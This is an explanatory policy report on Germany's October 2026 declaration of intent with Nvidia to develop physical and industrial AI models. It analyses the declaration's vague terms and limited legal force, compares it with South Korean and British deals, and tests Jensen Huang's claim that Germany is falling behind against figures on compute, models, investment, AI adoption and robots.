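# Germany's October 2026 AI partnership with Nvidia

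## The parties, the terms and the road to the Berlin summit

On 19 October 2026 two German federal ministries and the American chip company Nvidia signed a joint declaration of intent to develop artificial intelligence (AI) models for factories, robots and vehicles. They signed it in Berlin around the time of the Invest in Germany Summit, a two-day event at which the federal government sought investors. The public announcements included no budget or delivery timetable.

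The document is formally a joint declaration of intent, the term used in Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*. Stanciuc (2026) calls it a memorandum of understanding in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, and the headline of Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) uses the word "deal". This report calls it the declaration.

### The parties

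EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026) reports that two ministries signed for Germany. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWE), under Katherina Reiche, handles industrial policy. The Federal Ministry for Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), under Dorothee Bär, funds research. The ministry for digital transformation did not sign, although its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had his own session on the digital economy and AI in the programme of the German Federal Government's *Invest in Germany Summit Berlin 2026* (2026). The finance ministry, which would have to agree to any large spending, did not sign either.

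Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, gave the declaration political support. He opened the summit and sat on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's blog post lists Merz among those who entered into the plan. That fairly reflects his political role but is imprecise about who signed.

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, makes most of its money from data-centre equipment. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for video games. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. A GPU performs thousands of the necessary calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The same chips then run the finished model. In *Chips*, a report based on material from the news agency dpa, Knauth (2026) describes Nvidia's data-centre products as the central engine of the AI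 boom.

Developers depend on Nvidia only partly because of its hardware. The company also sells complete servers, the networking to connect them, and software. Programmers use its CUDA platform to write code for its GPUs, and years of scientific and engineering software has been built to run on them. In the company blog post *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany’s Sovereign AI*, Markus Hacker names Siemens, Ansys and Cadence among the firms whose programs run faster on Nvidia's platforms. A manufacturer that wanted to switch to another supplier's chips would have to check, and perhaps rewrite, much of its software.

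Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $89 billion in a single quarter, 117% more than a year earlier, and one direct customer accounted for 16% of the company's quarterly sales, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia depends heavily on a few very large buyers, so it has an obvious reason to want manufacturers as customers too. Huang has pitched manufacturers in much the same way for years. Nvidia calls a data centre for AI an "AI factory", and Hacker quotes him telling manufacturers in 2025 that they need two factories: "one for making things, and one for creating the intelligence that powers them."

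### The terms

Physical AI is Nvidia's term for AI that senses and acts in the real world. According to Knauth, the company means robots, self-driving cars and the machinery of automated plants. *Physical AI* (2026), a report by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, defines it similarly, as systems that can perceive, understand and reason about the physical world and act in it with a purpose. An example would be a robot arm that uses a camera to find a loose casting in a bin, works out how to grip it and sets it in a lathe. Carmakers have used robot arms for decades, but traditionally an engineer programs every movement beforehand. With physical AI, a model determines the movement from the camera's picture, so the casting doesn't have to lie in the same place each time.

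Industrial AI is the wider term, covering AI that helps to design, plan, run or maintain production, whether or not it moves a machine. Production planning software, for example, can reorder the day's jobs without handling a workpiece. EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) reports that the engineering group Siemens is testing AI applications linked to Nvidia at its factory in Erlangen, and that it expects savings from uses including AI-assisted production planning.

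Official statements about the partnership use both terms, but the distinction matters because the two kinds of model need different data. A model that steers a robot learns from video and records of movement, while one that plans production learns from orders, machine running times and stock levels. A company might be willing to share one kind of data but not the other.

Much current work in either field starts from a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Older factory software tended to do one job. For example, a camera system on a bottling line could spot a crooked label and nothing else. A foundation model that handles images and text could check the labels and also search ten years of maintenance logs for the cause of a recurring jam.

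Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open model publishes these weights, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run them. A gearbox maker could run such a model on a server in its own building, without its design drawings ever leaving the site. Even with an open model, the developer can keep the training data and code private, and the licence can set conditions.

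Post-training is further training that adapts an existing model to a field or a task. If the gearbox maker has several thousand photographs of gear teeth, each with an inspector's verdict, it could train the downloaded model on them until the model's verdicts mostly match the inspector's. This usually takes far less data and computing than building a foundation model from scratch, and the declaration's backers are counting on that difference. The government has named Nvidia's open models as possible starting points, which would spare Germany the cost of the first and most expensive stage.

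The Mittelstand is the German name for the country's small and medium-sized companies. Many are specialised manufacturers, often family-owned. A typical example is a firm of 300 people that makes only gearboxes for packaging machines. Nvidia's *Germany Builds Its AI Autobahn With NVIDIA* puts the Mittelstand at 99% of German enterprises and more than half of economic output. The 99% includes bakeries and tax advisers as well as machine builders, so the share of output better explains why politicians care. At the summit, Merz called the Mittelstand Germany's biggest advantage and, in Stanciuc's account, appealed to it directly: "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data."

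### A country short of investment

Beyond AI, the government wanted the summit to encourage private companies to invest more in Germany, because investment had recently fallen. EconoTimes' *Germany Courts Investors at Berlin Summit After 2025 Investment Drop* (2026) cites Federal Statistical Office figures showing that price-adjusted investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, fell 0.5% in 2025. Investment in machinery and equipment alone fell 2.3%.

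Allianz Research, the economics department of the insurer Allianz, estimates that German fixed investment was 6.4% lower in 2025 than in 2019. Over the same period, investment rose 6.7% in the rest of the eurozone and 20.2% in the United States. If German investment had kept pace with the rest of the eurozone, it would have been about 14% higher in 2025.

The decline in machinery affects the plan with Nvidia most directly. Factories get AI largely through new equipment, in the form of robots, sensors and controls, so a company that delays a new production line also delays adopting AI. Better models would not help it much until it started buying equipment again.

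Germany's growth has been poor too. When Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia presented their joint data centre in November 2025, an AFP report on SpaceDaily said the country had been in recession for two years. Stanciuc adds that Merz is under pressure to produce growth, and that carmakers, chemical companies and engineering firms face strong competition from abroad. The partnership is supposed to help these industries.

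Allianz Research blames weak investment on high energy and labour costs, bureaucracy, skills shortages and trouble with financing. AI could plausibly ease the skills shortage and lower some labour costs, but it will do little about electricity prices, and models trained on factory data will not speed up building permits. The government has other instruments for those problems, including the Deutschlandfonds, which is meant to use about €30 billion in public guarantees and equity to attract €130 billion of private money.

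Around 200 executives came to the summit. Merz announced commitments of about €230 billion, including previously announced projects, according to *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026), a report on the official portal deutschland.de. Amazon alone plans to spend more than €16 billion in Germany in 2027. Made for Germany, a business initiative that Siemens and Deutsche Bank set up, published an estimate of €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion in potential investment and financing through 2035. EconoTimes rightly warns that this is an estimate of potential, not a pledge. The initiative's 147 members have firmer plans to invest more than €850 billion between 2025 and 2028, and they invested over €200 billion of that in 2025.

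Nvidia said the same day that it would take stakes in the German start-ups Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. It did not disclose the amounts, but described the investments as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion across Europe. They are separate from the declaration, although much of the coverage conflated the two.

### From June 2025 to the signing

The declaration came sixteen months after Merz and Huang first agreed to work together on AI for German industry.

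- June 2025: Merz and Huang met during Huang's European tour. Nvidia promised hardware, software and expertise, and said it would invest with German partners in computing for industry, as heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI* reports. Deutsche Telekom was the partner for the initial project. The German state was to act as "anchor customer", meaning a large and dependable early buyer.

- July 2025: The federal cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda, its programme for key technologies, with AI among them. The programme also earmarks money for investment.

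- 4 November 2025: Huang and Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, presented the Industrial AI Cloud in Berlin. This is a data centre in Munich with thousands of Nvidia chips, for use by industry, research and the public sector. Deutsche Telekom (2025) said that it would provide the physical infrastructure and that the software company SAP would supply its platform and applications. NVIDIA gave early 2026 as the start of operation.

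- 15 October 2026: The business daily *Handelsblatt* reported plans for a state-backed industrial AI partnership with Nvidia, with public money in the hundreds of millions of euros.

- 16 October 2026: Government circles confirmed the *Handelsblatt* report, according to Knauth, and the announcement looked likely for the summit's opening evening.

- 19 October 2026: In the morning the official portal published *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), which said that around a dozen German companies were expected to take part, including Siemens, the carmaker Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs. Shortly before ten that night, ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) carried the news that the two ministries had signed. Huang used the visit to warn that Germany is falling behind in AI, a remark that made headlines of its own, as in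 Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026).

In 2025 Merz and Huang were mainly arranging for computing power: who would buy the chips, house them and rent time on them. The declaration instead concerns the models that might run on such chips. If *Handelsblatt* reported the plans correctly, the state's expected role also grew, from data centre customer to a funder of model development.

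The role of the dozen companies is less clear. Reports of the signing name only the two ministries and Nvidia as signatories. The models are supposed to draw on manufacturers' data and expertise, and by the night of the signing manufacturers had been invited to join and some were expected to, but none had signed the declaration. The government says it wants industry and researchers to join the work, and it intends to reach smaller firms through Plattform Industrie 4.0, an existing network of policymakers, companies, researchers and trade groups for digital manufacturing.

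## What was signed and what it commits anyone to

The declaration states a shared aim for the two ministries and Nvidia but leaves nearly everything else open. *Bundesregierung unterzeichnet Absichtserklärung mit Nvidia* (2026), published on the day of the signing, reports the economy ministry's announcement that the parties want to advance the development of AI models for physical AI. Stanciuc found that the ministry gave few further details and that Nvidia's company blog gave more. Much of the press coverage of the agreement therefore relied on information from Nvidia.

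### The contents

Telecompaper quotes the government as also wanting to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use" and to build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe. These aims go beyond models for physical AI, which may be of no use to a gearbox maker that only wants software to plan its orders.

It is less clear whether the declaration covers open models, because two EconoTimes reports from the morning of 20 October differ. In the first, the declaration concerns physical AI, and the government describes its plans for specialised, open industrial models separately. The second, published five hours later, describes such models as one focus of the declaration. If the second report is right, Nvidia has endorsed the idea that others should be able to download the resulting models; otherwise, openness is a German goal to which Nvidia has not committed.

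The government named two families of Nvidia models as possible starting points: Nemotron, for language and reasoning, and Cosmos, for simulating physical scenes. Because these are only "possible" starting points, the ministries can choose something else. Nvidia gives up very little, because it already offers these models to everyone, and a German research institute could have started from them without any declaration. Two days after the signing, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented new versions of both for organisations to adapt with their own data and run on infrastructure they control. The partnership adds something only if Nvidia also contributes resources that don't come with the models, such as its engineers' time or computing capacity.

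Accounts differ slightly on how Nvidia is involved in the plans for Plattform Industrie 4.0. EconoTimes describes a government plan to use the network. 张 reports in *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国，黄仁勋：昔日科技强国掉队，让我十分痛心*, a summary of Nvidia's blog post for a Chinese financial news site, that Nvidia and the network already have a framework for working together and that the new cooperation will include it. Either way, such a network can find test users and pass on advice, but it can't require a family firm to take part.

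### Legal force

Under German law, a contract exists only if both parties intend to be bound (*Rechtsbindungswille*). A declaration of intent (*Absichtserklärung*) normally signals that they do not. It records what the parties hope to do and leaves the duties to later contracts. Courts look at the wording more than the title, so a single clause can still be binding. In business, binding clauses tend to cover confidentiality, exclusive negotiations or who bears which costs. The public announcements of October mention none of these.

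Even a non-binding paper can have legal consequences. Under section 311 of the German Civil Code, negotiating parties owe each other a duty of care. If one leads the other to believe a contract is certain and then withdraws without good reason, it may have to reimburse what the other spent relying on that belief, though it would not have to conclude the contract. Such a claim looks unlikely here because the parties have announced neither a sum nor a task that anyone could have relied on.

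Another obstacle on the German side is that a minister's signature does not release money. Parliament decides federal spending in the annual budget, and a ministry that wants to commit money for later years needs an authorisation in that budget under section 38 of the Federal Budget Code. The ministry must then either give grants to companies or institutes, within the limits of European Union rules on state aid, or buy the work. If it buys the work, it must generally invite competing bids once the contract exceeds a certain value. The ministries could not simply have promised Nvidia a large order in October, because a rival chip company could have challenged it.

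Intel's planned chip plant in Magdeburg is a useful precedent. In June 2023 the federal government and Intel signed a letter of intent that was far more specific than anything announced with Nvidia. It covered two factories on a known site, an investment of more than €30 billion and federal support of €9.9 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, and the government did not pay the €9.9 billion.

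The letter did not bind Intel to its plans, but it also spared taxpayers a large loss when Intel's business deteriorated. The declaration with Nvidia similarly lets either side drop the project at little cost, which is a weakness if the models turn out to be worth having but a protection if they don't.

Declarations of this kind do have practical effects. Officials in the two ministries can now spend working hours on the project, and companies know whom to approach. Merz also faces some political pressure because he personally backed the plan in front of 200 investors. He has proposed meeting Huang at least once a year to review Germany's progress in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which relies on Nvidia's account of their conversation. This is the closest thing to a review that anyone has announced, but it is still only a proposal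 and doesn't mention reviewing Nvidia's progress.

### Who stands behind each item

The table separates the announced and reported items by origin.

| Item | Origin | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for physical AI | Declaration | Shared aim |
| Specialised, open industrial models | Declaration or government; EconoTimes has given both | Aim |
| Nemotron and Cosmos as starting points | Government | Possibility |
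| Use of industrial data and engineering expertise | Government | Aim |
| Smaller firms to join through Plattform Industrie 4.0 | Government | Plan |
| Around a dozen companies, among them Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs | Official portal, before the signing | Expectation |
| Yearly meeting between Merz and Huang | Merz, in Nvidia's account | Proposal |
| Stakes in four German start-ups | Nvidia | Plan, without amounts |
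| Nearly $10 billion across Europe | Nvidia | Commitment in one account, past spending in another |
| Public money in the hundreds of millions of euros | Press (*Handelsblatt*) | Part of an earlier proposal |
| Computing and training in Deutsche Telekom's cloud, at public expense | Press (*Handelsblatt*) | Part of an earlier proposal |

The money and computing, which would cost the German state most, appear only in the *Handelsblatt* report. The report may well be accurate, but the ministries did not repeat the sum when they signed, so readers should not take it for one of the declaration's terms when an article about the declaration mentions it.

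The official portal's list of expected participants needs similar care, because a company can be willing to be listed and still withhold its data and engineers until it has seen a contract.

### What the parties left out

The declaration of intent leaves out enough that two people could read the announcements and imagine quite different projects, although such a document can reasonably be short.

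- There is no budget, and no word on how the parties would divide the costs. A few million euros would pay for some trial projects with existing models. Hundreds of millions could pay for serious training runs.

- There is no timetable. New versions of Nemotron and Cosmos came out within two days of the signing, so a project that takes a year to find its partners may start from a different model than the one its planners had in mind.

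- Nvidia has not listed its contribution. It could lend staff, discount its chips, open some of its training data or simply give advice.

- Nobody has said who will own the finished models. If the ministries pay through ordinary research grants, the recipients normally keep the rights to their results and have to show how they will exploit them. If the state buys the work instead, it can ask for the rights itself.

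- "Open" has no definition. The parties could publish the weights under a licence that lets any company use them commercially, or under one that forbids it.

- The government wants the models to draw on industrial data, but the announcements contain no rules on who may see the data or what happens to them if a company leaves.

- No organisation has the job of running the project. Two ministries, a chip company, a dozen manufacturers and a network of associations would all have a claim to be heard.

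- There is no measure of success. The government cites productivity, competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and it has attached no figure to any of them.

Ownership and Nvidia's contribution are probably the most urgent of these. A ministry can add money in a later budget and set a date at any time, but ownership of a model is much harder to settle after several companies have put their data into it. Until Nvidia's contribution is known, officials cannot tell whether Germany is getting help with its models or mainly a reason to rent more Nvidia chips.

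### Nvidia's start-up investments

Nvidia plans to take stakes in four German start-ups, but only Agile Robots, which builds AI-driven robots for manufacturing, logistics and healthcare, obviously fits the subject of the declaration. Avelios Medical, according to 张, makes hospital management software, Mirelo develops models that generate video and audio, and Reflex Aerospace designs and builds satellites. All four may be good investments, but buying shares in a satellite maker doesn't provide manufacturers with a model to download or give the German state any rights.

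It is unclear how much of the nearly $10 billion is still to be spent. In a blog post on 19 October, Nvidia called it a commitment to Europe, with money for companies, universities and research institutions. trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) quotes Huang as saying two days later, when he opened Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, that the company had invested nearly $10 billion over the preceding year. If he meant the same sum, Nvidia has already spent much of it, and Germany can't count on it as new money.

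The summary at the top of the trend article is also wrong to describe the whole $10 billion as investment in 14 start-ups. In the speech, Huang mentioned the 14 separately, as stakes Nvidia had announced in the previous week alone. Four of the company's recent investments were in France, where Huang had also met President Emmanuel Macron, so the German deals came at the end of a European tour. Huang also said Nvidia had more than 12,000 partnerships, which suggests that the company uses the word loosely.

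Huang put Nvidia's investment in Germany alone at nearly $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). That would be about a tenth of the European total. The figure covers Nvidia's investments in the country and does not oblige the company to pay for the models in the declaration.

Nvidia owns part of Black Forest Labs, which the government expects to take part in the partnership, and part of Neura Robotics, a German robot maker. If the ministries later gave Black Forest Labs a grant to adapt Cosmos on rented Nvidia chips, Nvidia would be the supplier of the model, the maker of the hardware and a shareholder in the recipient. That would be lawful, and a start-up that Nvidia has backed may be the best candidate. But the ministries would be wise to have people with no tie to Nvidia choose who gets the money.

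Siemens and Nvidia's joint work in Erlangen is also an arrangement between two companies, and it would presumably have gone ahead without the declaration.

### Amazon and Made for Germany

Amazon's planned spending in Germany has even less to do with the partnership. Amazon will be investing in its own business, which includes a cloud that competes with Deutsche Telekom's for industrial customers and AI chips it designs as an alternative to Nvidia's.

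The summit's largest figures came from Made for Germany. The range of €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion is an estimate of potential across AI, industry, energy, infrastructure and defence, while the €850 billion is what the members themselves plan to spend from 2025 through 2028.

The companies' planned spending can be checked because their boards approve projects and their accounts record the money going out. The plan includes more than €200 billion for 2025, a year that is already over. No board has approved the estimate of potential investment by 2035, so nobody will have broken a promise if the money fails to arrive. The low and high ends of that estimate differ by €1.2 trillion, which is more than the members' entire four-year plan. The upper end presumably depends on reforms the government has yet to carry out, since the initiative itself names high costs and regulation as obstacles to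 further investment.

Subtracting the €200 billion for 2025 from the €850 billion leaves about €650 billion for the next three years, or roughly €217 billion a year. The members therefore plan to keep investing at about their 2025 pace. That pace would not reach the estimated potential for 2026 to 2035, which would require Germany to invest €290 billion to €410 billion a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the estimate also counts financing and covers more than the initiative's members.

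The €850 billion figure also calls for some caution. When the initiative started in July 2025, its 61 companies cited €631 billion in investment through 2028, including projects they had already planned. Membership has since more than doubled, so at least part of the increase must come from new members' existing plans, which raise the total without any new investment.

None of the €850 billion is committed to the models. AI is one of five fields in the estimate, and the members' plans also cover their ordinary business, so a carmaker's new paint shop would count. The partnership would receive some of the money only if a member decided to spend its own funds on developing a shared model, which its competitors could then download.

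### South Korea and the United Kingdom

Other governments have made agreements with Nvidia, some with specific figures. South Korea's is the closest to Germany's in subject. On 31 October 2025, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, the government and Nvidia announced that the country would get more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. Up to 50,000 were for public use through Korean cloud companies, up to 50,000 each were for the Samsung, SK and Hyundai groups, and the internet company Naver was to get more than 60,000.

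At the same time, the Korean science ministry, Hyundai Motor Group and Nvidia signed a memorandum on physical AI, with plans for a data centre, two development centres and an investment of about $3 billion. Like the German declaration, it was not a purchase contract. But the parties named a sum, and one of them, Hyundai, has its own factories and robots.

The firmest part of the Korean package, a first order of some 13,000 chips, was already funded when the total of 50,000 was announced. Parliament had approved about 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, for GPUs in spring 2025. The ministry had used that money to line up the chips and had chosen three cloud companies to run them before Huang arrived in Gyeongju.

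The British government's own agreements with Nvidia were more modest. In June 2025 it signed two memoranda with the company, one on training people in AI skills and the other on university research into AI for communication networks. In September, during President Donald Trump's state visit, Nvidia and its partners announced plans to install up to 120,000 GPUs in British data centres by the end of 2026, at a cost of up to £11 billion. These were company plans, and "up to" allows for much less, but they included a number and a date, so outsiders will be able to check whether the companies met them.

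The clearest public result in Britain is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which the state acquired through ordinary procurement. It went into full operation in July 2025. The government had committed £225 million to it in 2023, well before signing either memorandum. In both countries, the clearest public results came from budget decisions that ministers made before they shared a stage with Huang. Germany has so far announced no such decision for the models in the declaration.

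South Korea also shows how a state can hold model developers to account. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, gave them computing and data support, and told them it would test their work regularly and eliminate the weakest. Nvidia was to help the programme with software and Nemotron data sets. In January 2026, after the first evaluation, the ministry dropped two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company and the buyer of those 60,000 GPUs.

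## Checking Huang's warning that Germany is falling behind

Germany trails the United States by a wide margin in data centres, leading AI models and start-up funding, as Jensen Huang warned. But his warning is wrong about industrial robots and too gloomy about companies' use of AI, where Germany is above the European average. Huang later sounded far more hopeful on stage with Merz.

### What Huang said

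The remark that made the headlines probably came from an interview in London, at most a few days before the summit. 张, relaying a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, writes that Huang told an interviewer there that nothing pained him more than seeing a country with first-rate technology so far behind. He suspected that Europeans overthink things, and said Germany had plenty of talent and should just get on with it.

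The timing suggests that Huang is more likely to have said this in London than in Berlin. A version from the Russian broadcaster RT, which 张 also passes on, places the remark in Berlin on 19 October. But Euronews' *NVIDIA-Chef in Berlin* (2026) reported it at 11:48 that morning, and Rundschau Online's *Nvidia-Chef sieht Deutschland „weit abgehängt“* (2026) did so while Huang was still expected in Berlin. The summit opened only that evening, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Investitionsgipfel in Berlin* (2026). Huang may have repeated the remark in Berlin, but he can't have made it first on the summit stage. Neither the Guancha nor the RT version names the interviewer.

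The two versions also differ slightly in wording. In Guancha's version, Huang says Germany still has first-rate technology but is far behind, while in RT's he says it used to be advanced and no longer is. In both, he is talking about technology in general, which the German headlines narrowed to AI. He criticized Britain too, saying in London that the British had a million reasons to win but somehow always found a reason not to, as 张 reports.

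Huang was much kinder on stage with Merz that evening. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "electrons will never replace atoms", by which he meant that software would not make engineering obsolete. He called Germany's manufacturing data and expertise a natural resource that belongs to the nation, and said the country should import AI technology but keep its knowledge at home. He still spoke with urgency, saying "You don't have another chance."

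Two days later, at Nvidia's conference in Berlin, he told about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists that Europe's AI economy was starting and accelerating, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen headlined its report *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht Europa als KI-Schlüsselakteur* (2026), or "Nvidia chief Huang sees Europe as a key AI player". ntv's *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that he called on German business the same day to concentrate entirely on using AI.

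Huang can hold all these views at once because a country can be far behind and still have begun to make progress. But someone who saw only the interview would think Germany had lost, while someone who saw only the conference speech would think it was doing well.

### Merz's answer

Merz responded by proposing the yearly meetings and saying he hoped Huang would be "extremely happy" about Germany as a place to invest, according to EconoTimes, which relies on Nvidia's account. He seems to have accepted much of Huang's warning, since Huang credited him with the idea that Germany needs to "re-engineer" itself. This isn't surprising, because Merz was courting investors and also wanted German companies to move faster, so it helped him to have a famous guest urge them to do so.

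He also asked about regulation. According to 张's short account, Huang replied that there was no industry yet and therefore nothing to regulate. This answer is weak for Germany, which has AI developers such as the translation company DeepL and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The European Union's AI Act also covers companies that only use AI, for instance to sort job applications, and a country has plenty of those even if it buys all its models abroad.

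### The figures

"Far behind" is too vague to test, so the table splits it into things that people have counted. The data-centre figures come from Bitkom, the model and investment figures from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's umbrella organisation. The figures cover 2023 to 2025, so they miss the most recent models and building projects.

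| Measure | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, 2024–25 | 3 GW | 48 GW | 38 GW |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | $2 billion | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | 27,000 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2023 | 429 | 295 | 470 |

### Computing capacity

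The best-known comparison is for Europe as a whole. ABC News puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States at 75%. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recently used the same figures in the *Financial Times*. 张 shows a chart from the research institute Epoch AI that has matching figures and puts China at 15%. The chart dates from May 2025, so its figures were 17 months old when Huang spoke.

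Epoch AI based its estimate on a list of about 500 large AI computing clusters, compiled from company announcements, news reports and other public sources. It estimated that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The list omits clusters that their owners keep quiet about, and Chinese owners have had particular reason to do so since the United States restricted chip exports. The American lead is too large for these omissions to reverse, but the exact shares are unreliable.

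Germany has added capacity since then. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, opened in September 2025, and Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich followed. Both are large by European standards, but the American company xAI already had around 200,000 chips at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

Germany compares better on Bitkom's figures for data centres of every kind, including those that only store email or run online shops. The United States has sixteen times Germany's capacity but also four times its population, so it has about four times as much capacity per inhabitant. China has slightly less per inhabitant than Germany. However, training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place, so absolute size matters for training, not capacity per inhabitant.

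Both sets of figures show where the machines are, but not who uses them. If a German carmaker rents chips in Virginia, its engineers get the results, but the chips count toward the American total. The gap therefore hurts Germany less as a user of AI than as a place to build data centres, although a company that can't send its data abroad needs capacity in Germany.

### Notable models

Epoch AI also keeps the list of notable models that Stanford uses. A model qualifies if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, became historically important or attracted very many citations or users. By this count, Europe produced three notable models in 2024, all of them French. Germany produced five in 2023.

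One research group can noticeably change a count this small, so the fall from five to zero may look more dramatic than it is. The selection also involves judgement. Germany has no entry for 2024, although Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, released its image model FLUX.1 that August and it quickly became popular with developers.

Even a generous count would leave Germany far behind the United States and China, so Huang is right on this point. The gap may matter less to manufacturers, because anyone can download an open model, and a gearbox maker in Swabia has the same access to one as a competitor in Ohio. Germany does lose the business of making models and some of the experience that comes from it.

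### Private investment

American investors put about 55 times as much money into AI companies in 2024 as investors put into German ones. The American economy is a little over six times the size of Germany's, so relative to output the gap is smaller but still very large, at about nine to one.

China attracted less than five times the German sum with an economy four times as large, so the two countries were nearly level relative to output. But Stanford counts private money for start-ups, while the state and a few huge internet companies finance much of the work in China, so these figures don't show that Germany is keeping pace.

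The same limitation affects Germany. When Siemens pays its own engineers to build an AI tool for factory planning, the money isn't counted in the investment figures because no outside investor bought shares. Established companies do most of Germany's industrial research, so a count of start-up funding will understate German effort more than American effort. The difference is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish their AI spending separately.

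Europe has less venture capital than the United States, and a smaller share of it goes to AI. Between 2020 and 2025, AI received 18% of venture capital in Europe and 34% in the United States, according to 张.

### Use by companies

Published figures differ most on how many German companies use AI. For 2025, the Federal Statistical Office found that 26% did, Bitkom found 36%, and the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found 41%. All three figures can be right, because the organizations asked different companies different questions.

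The statistical office follows the rules of Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. It surveys companies with at least ten employees and asks about specific technologies, such as software that recognises images or generates text. Bitkom interviewed 604 companies with at least 20 employees, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The ifo Institute asked the companies in its regular business survey whether they used AI in their business processes, a broad phrase that could cover using a chatbot to draft letters.

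Larger companies are much more likely to use AI. In 2024 the statistical office found that 17% of companies with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 28% of those with 50 to 249 and 48% of larger ones. The average was only 20% because roughly four in five of the companies surveyed belong to the smallest group and each company counts equally. Without that group, the average would have been about 32%. A survey that excludes companies with fewer than 20 employees will therefore show higher AI use, even if it asks the same question.

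The wording of a survey also affects its results. The US Census Bureau long asked American companies whether they used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about any business function in late 2025, the reported share of users rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%. Few of the additional companies can have adopted AI in the meantime. Comparing the old American figure with ifo's 41% would have led to the absurd conclusion that Germany was four times as advanced.

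Eurostat's figures are better for comparing European countries because every country uses the same questions. In 2025, an average of 20% of EU companies used AI, six points below Germany's share. Denmark led with 42%, followed by Finland and Sweden. France produced all of Europe's notable AI models in 2024, but only about 10% of its companies used AI that year, half the German share. Having a national model developer evidently does not guarantee that a country's businesses will use AI.

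AI adoption in Germany is also rising fast. The statistical office's figure for the share of companies using AI was 12% in 2023, and ifo's figure tripled in two years. In the car industry, ifo found that 70% of companies used AI in 2025, compared with 21% of food producers.

Huang could fairly answer that most of this AI use is shallow. The partnership is mainly about factory production, but in the statistical office's 2024 survey, only about a quarter of the companies with AI, or about 5% of all companies, used it in production or in delivering their services. None of the three surveys measures how much a company gets out of AI. A company counts as a user whether it has one employee with a translation program or a fully automated inspection line.

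### Robots

Huang's claim is weakest in robotics, where his subject, machines that act in the physical world, is closest to Germany's traditional strengths. German factories have nearly 50% more robots per worker than American ones, and Germany buys more robots than any other European country. In 2024, it installed about three times as many per person as the United States and about 50% more than China.

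China's lead over Germany in robots per worker is doubtful. The IFR must have calculated its figure of 470 robots per 10,000 workers by dividing China's roughly 1.75 million robots by about 37 million workers. China's 2018 economic census found more than 100 million people in manufacturing, which would put China at fewer than 180 robots per 10,000 workers, well behind Germany.

China's growth is clear, though. It had fewer industrial robots than Germany in 2013, but by 2024 it had more than two million, about seven times Germany's total. Chinese manufacturers supplied over half of the robots China installed that year, while Germany's installations fell by 5%. KUKA, the best-known German robot maker, has belonged to the Chinese appliance group Midea since 2017. China overtook Germany as the largest exporter of machinery in 2020.

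Robots are also an imperfect measure of AI, because a factory full of conventional, pre-programmed robots may contain no AI at all. They do give Germany some head start. A plant with robots already has safety fences, maintenance staff and engineers who know how to fit a machine into a production line, so adding a camera and an AI model there may be easier than bringing robots to a factory that has none. But a company that has just bought conventional robots will want to keep them for ten years or more.

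### Overthinking and the last chance

Huang's explanation, that Europeans think too much, is harder to test than the gap itself. Some evidence fits it, such as 张's report that Finland halted a Google data centre because of forest clearance. Huang would presumably call that overthinking, but people who live near the forest might disagree.

Other delays have physical causes, such as long waits for a grid connection, which more daring managers would not shorten. In October Microsoft withdrew from a data centre that the British company Nscale plans in Essex. The site was due to open in 2027 but can't get electricity until after 2030. Amazon dropped a €300 million investment in Dublin because the grid lacked capacity. 张 puts the wait for a grid connection in Europe at seven to ten years and EU electricity prices at two to three times the American level. Neither project was German, but German industry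 also complains about high power prices and slow grid expansion.

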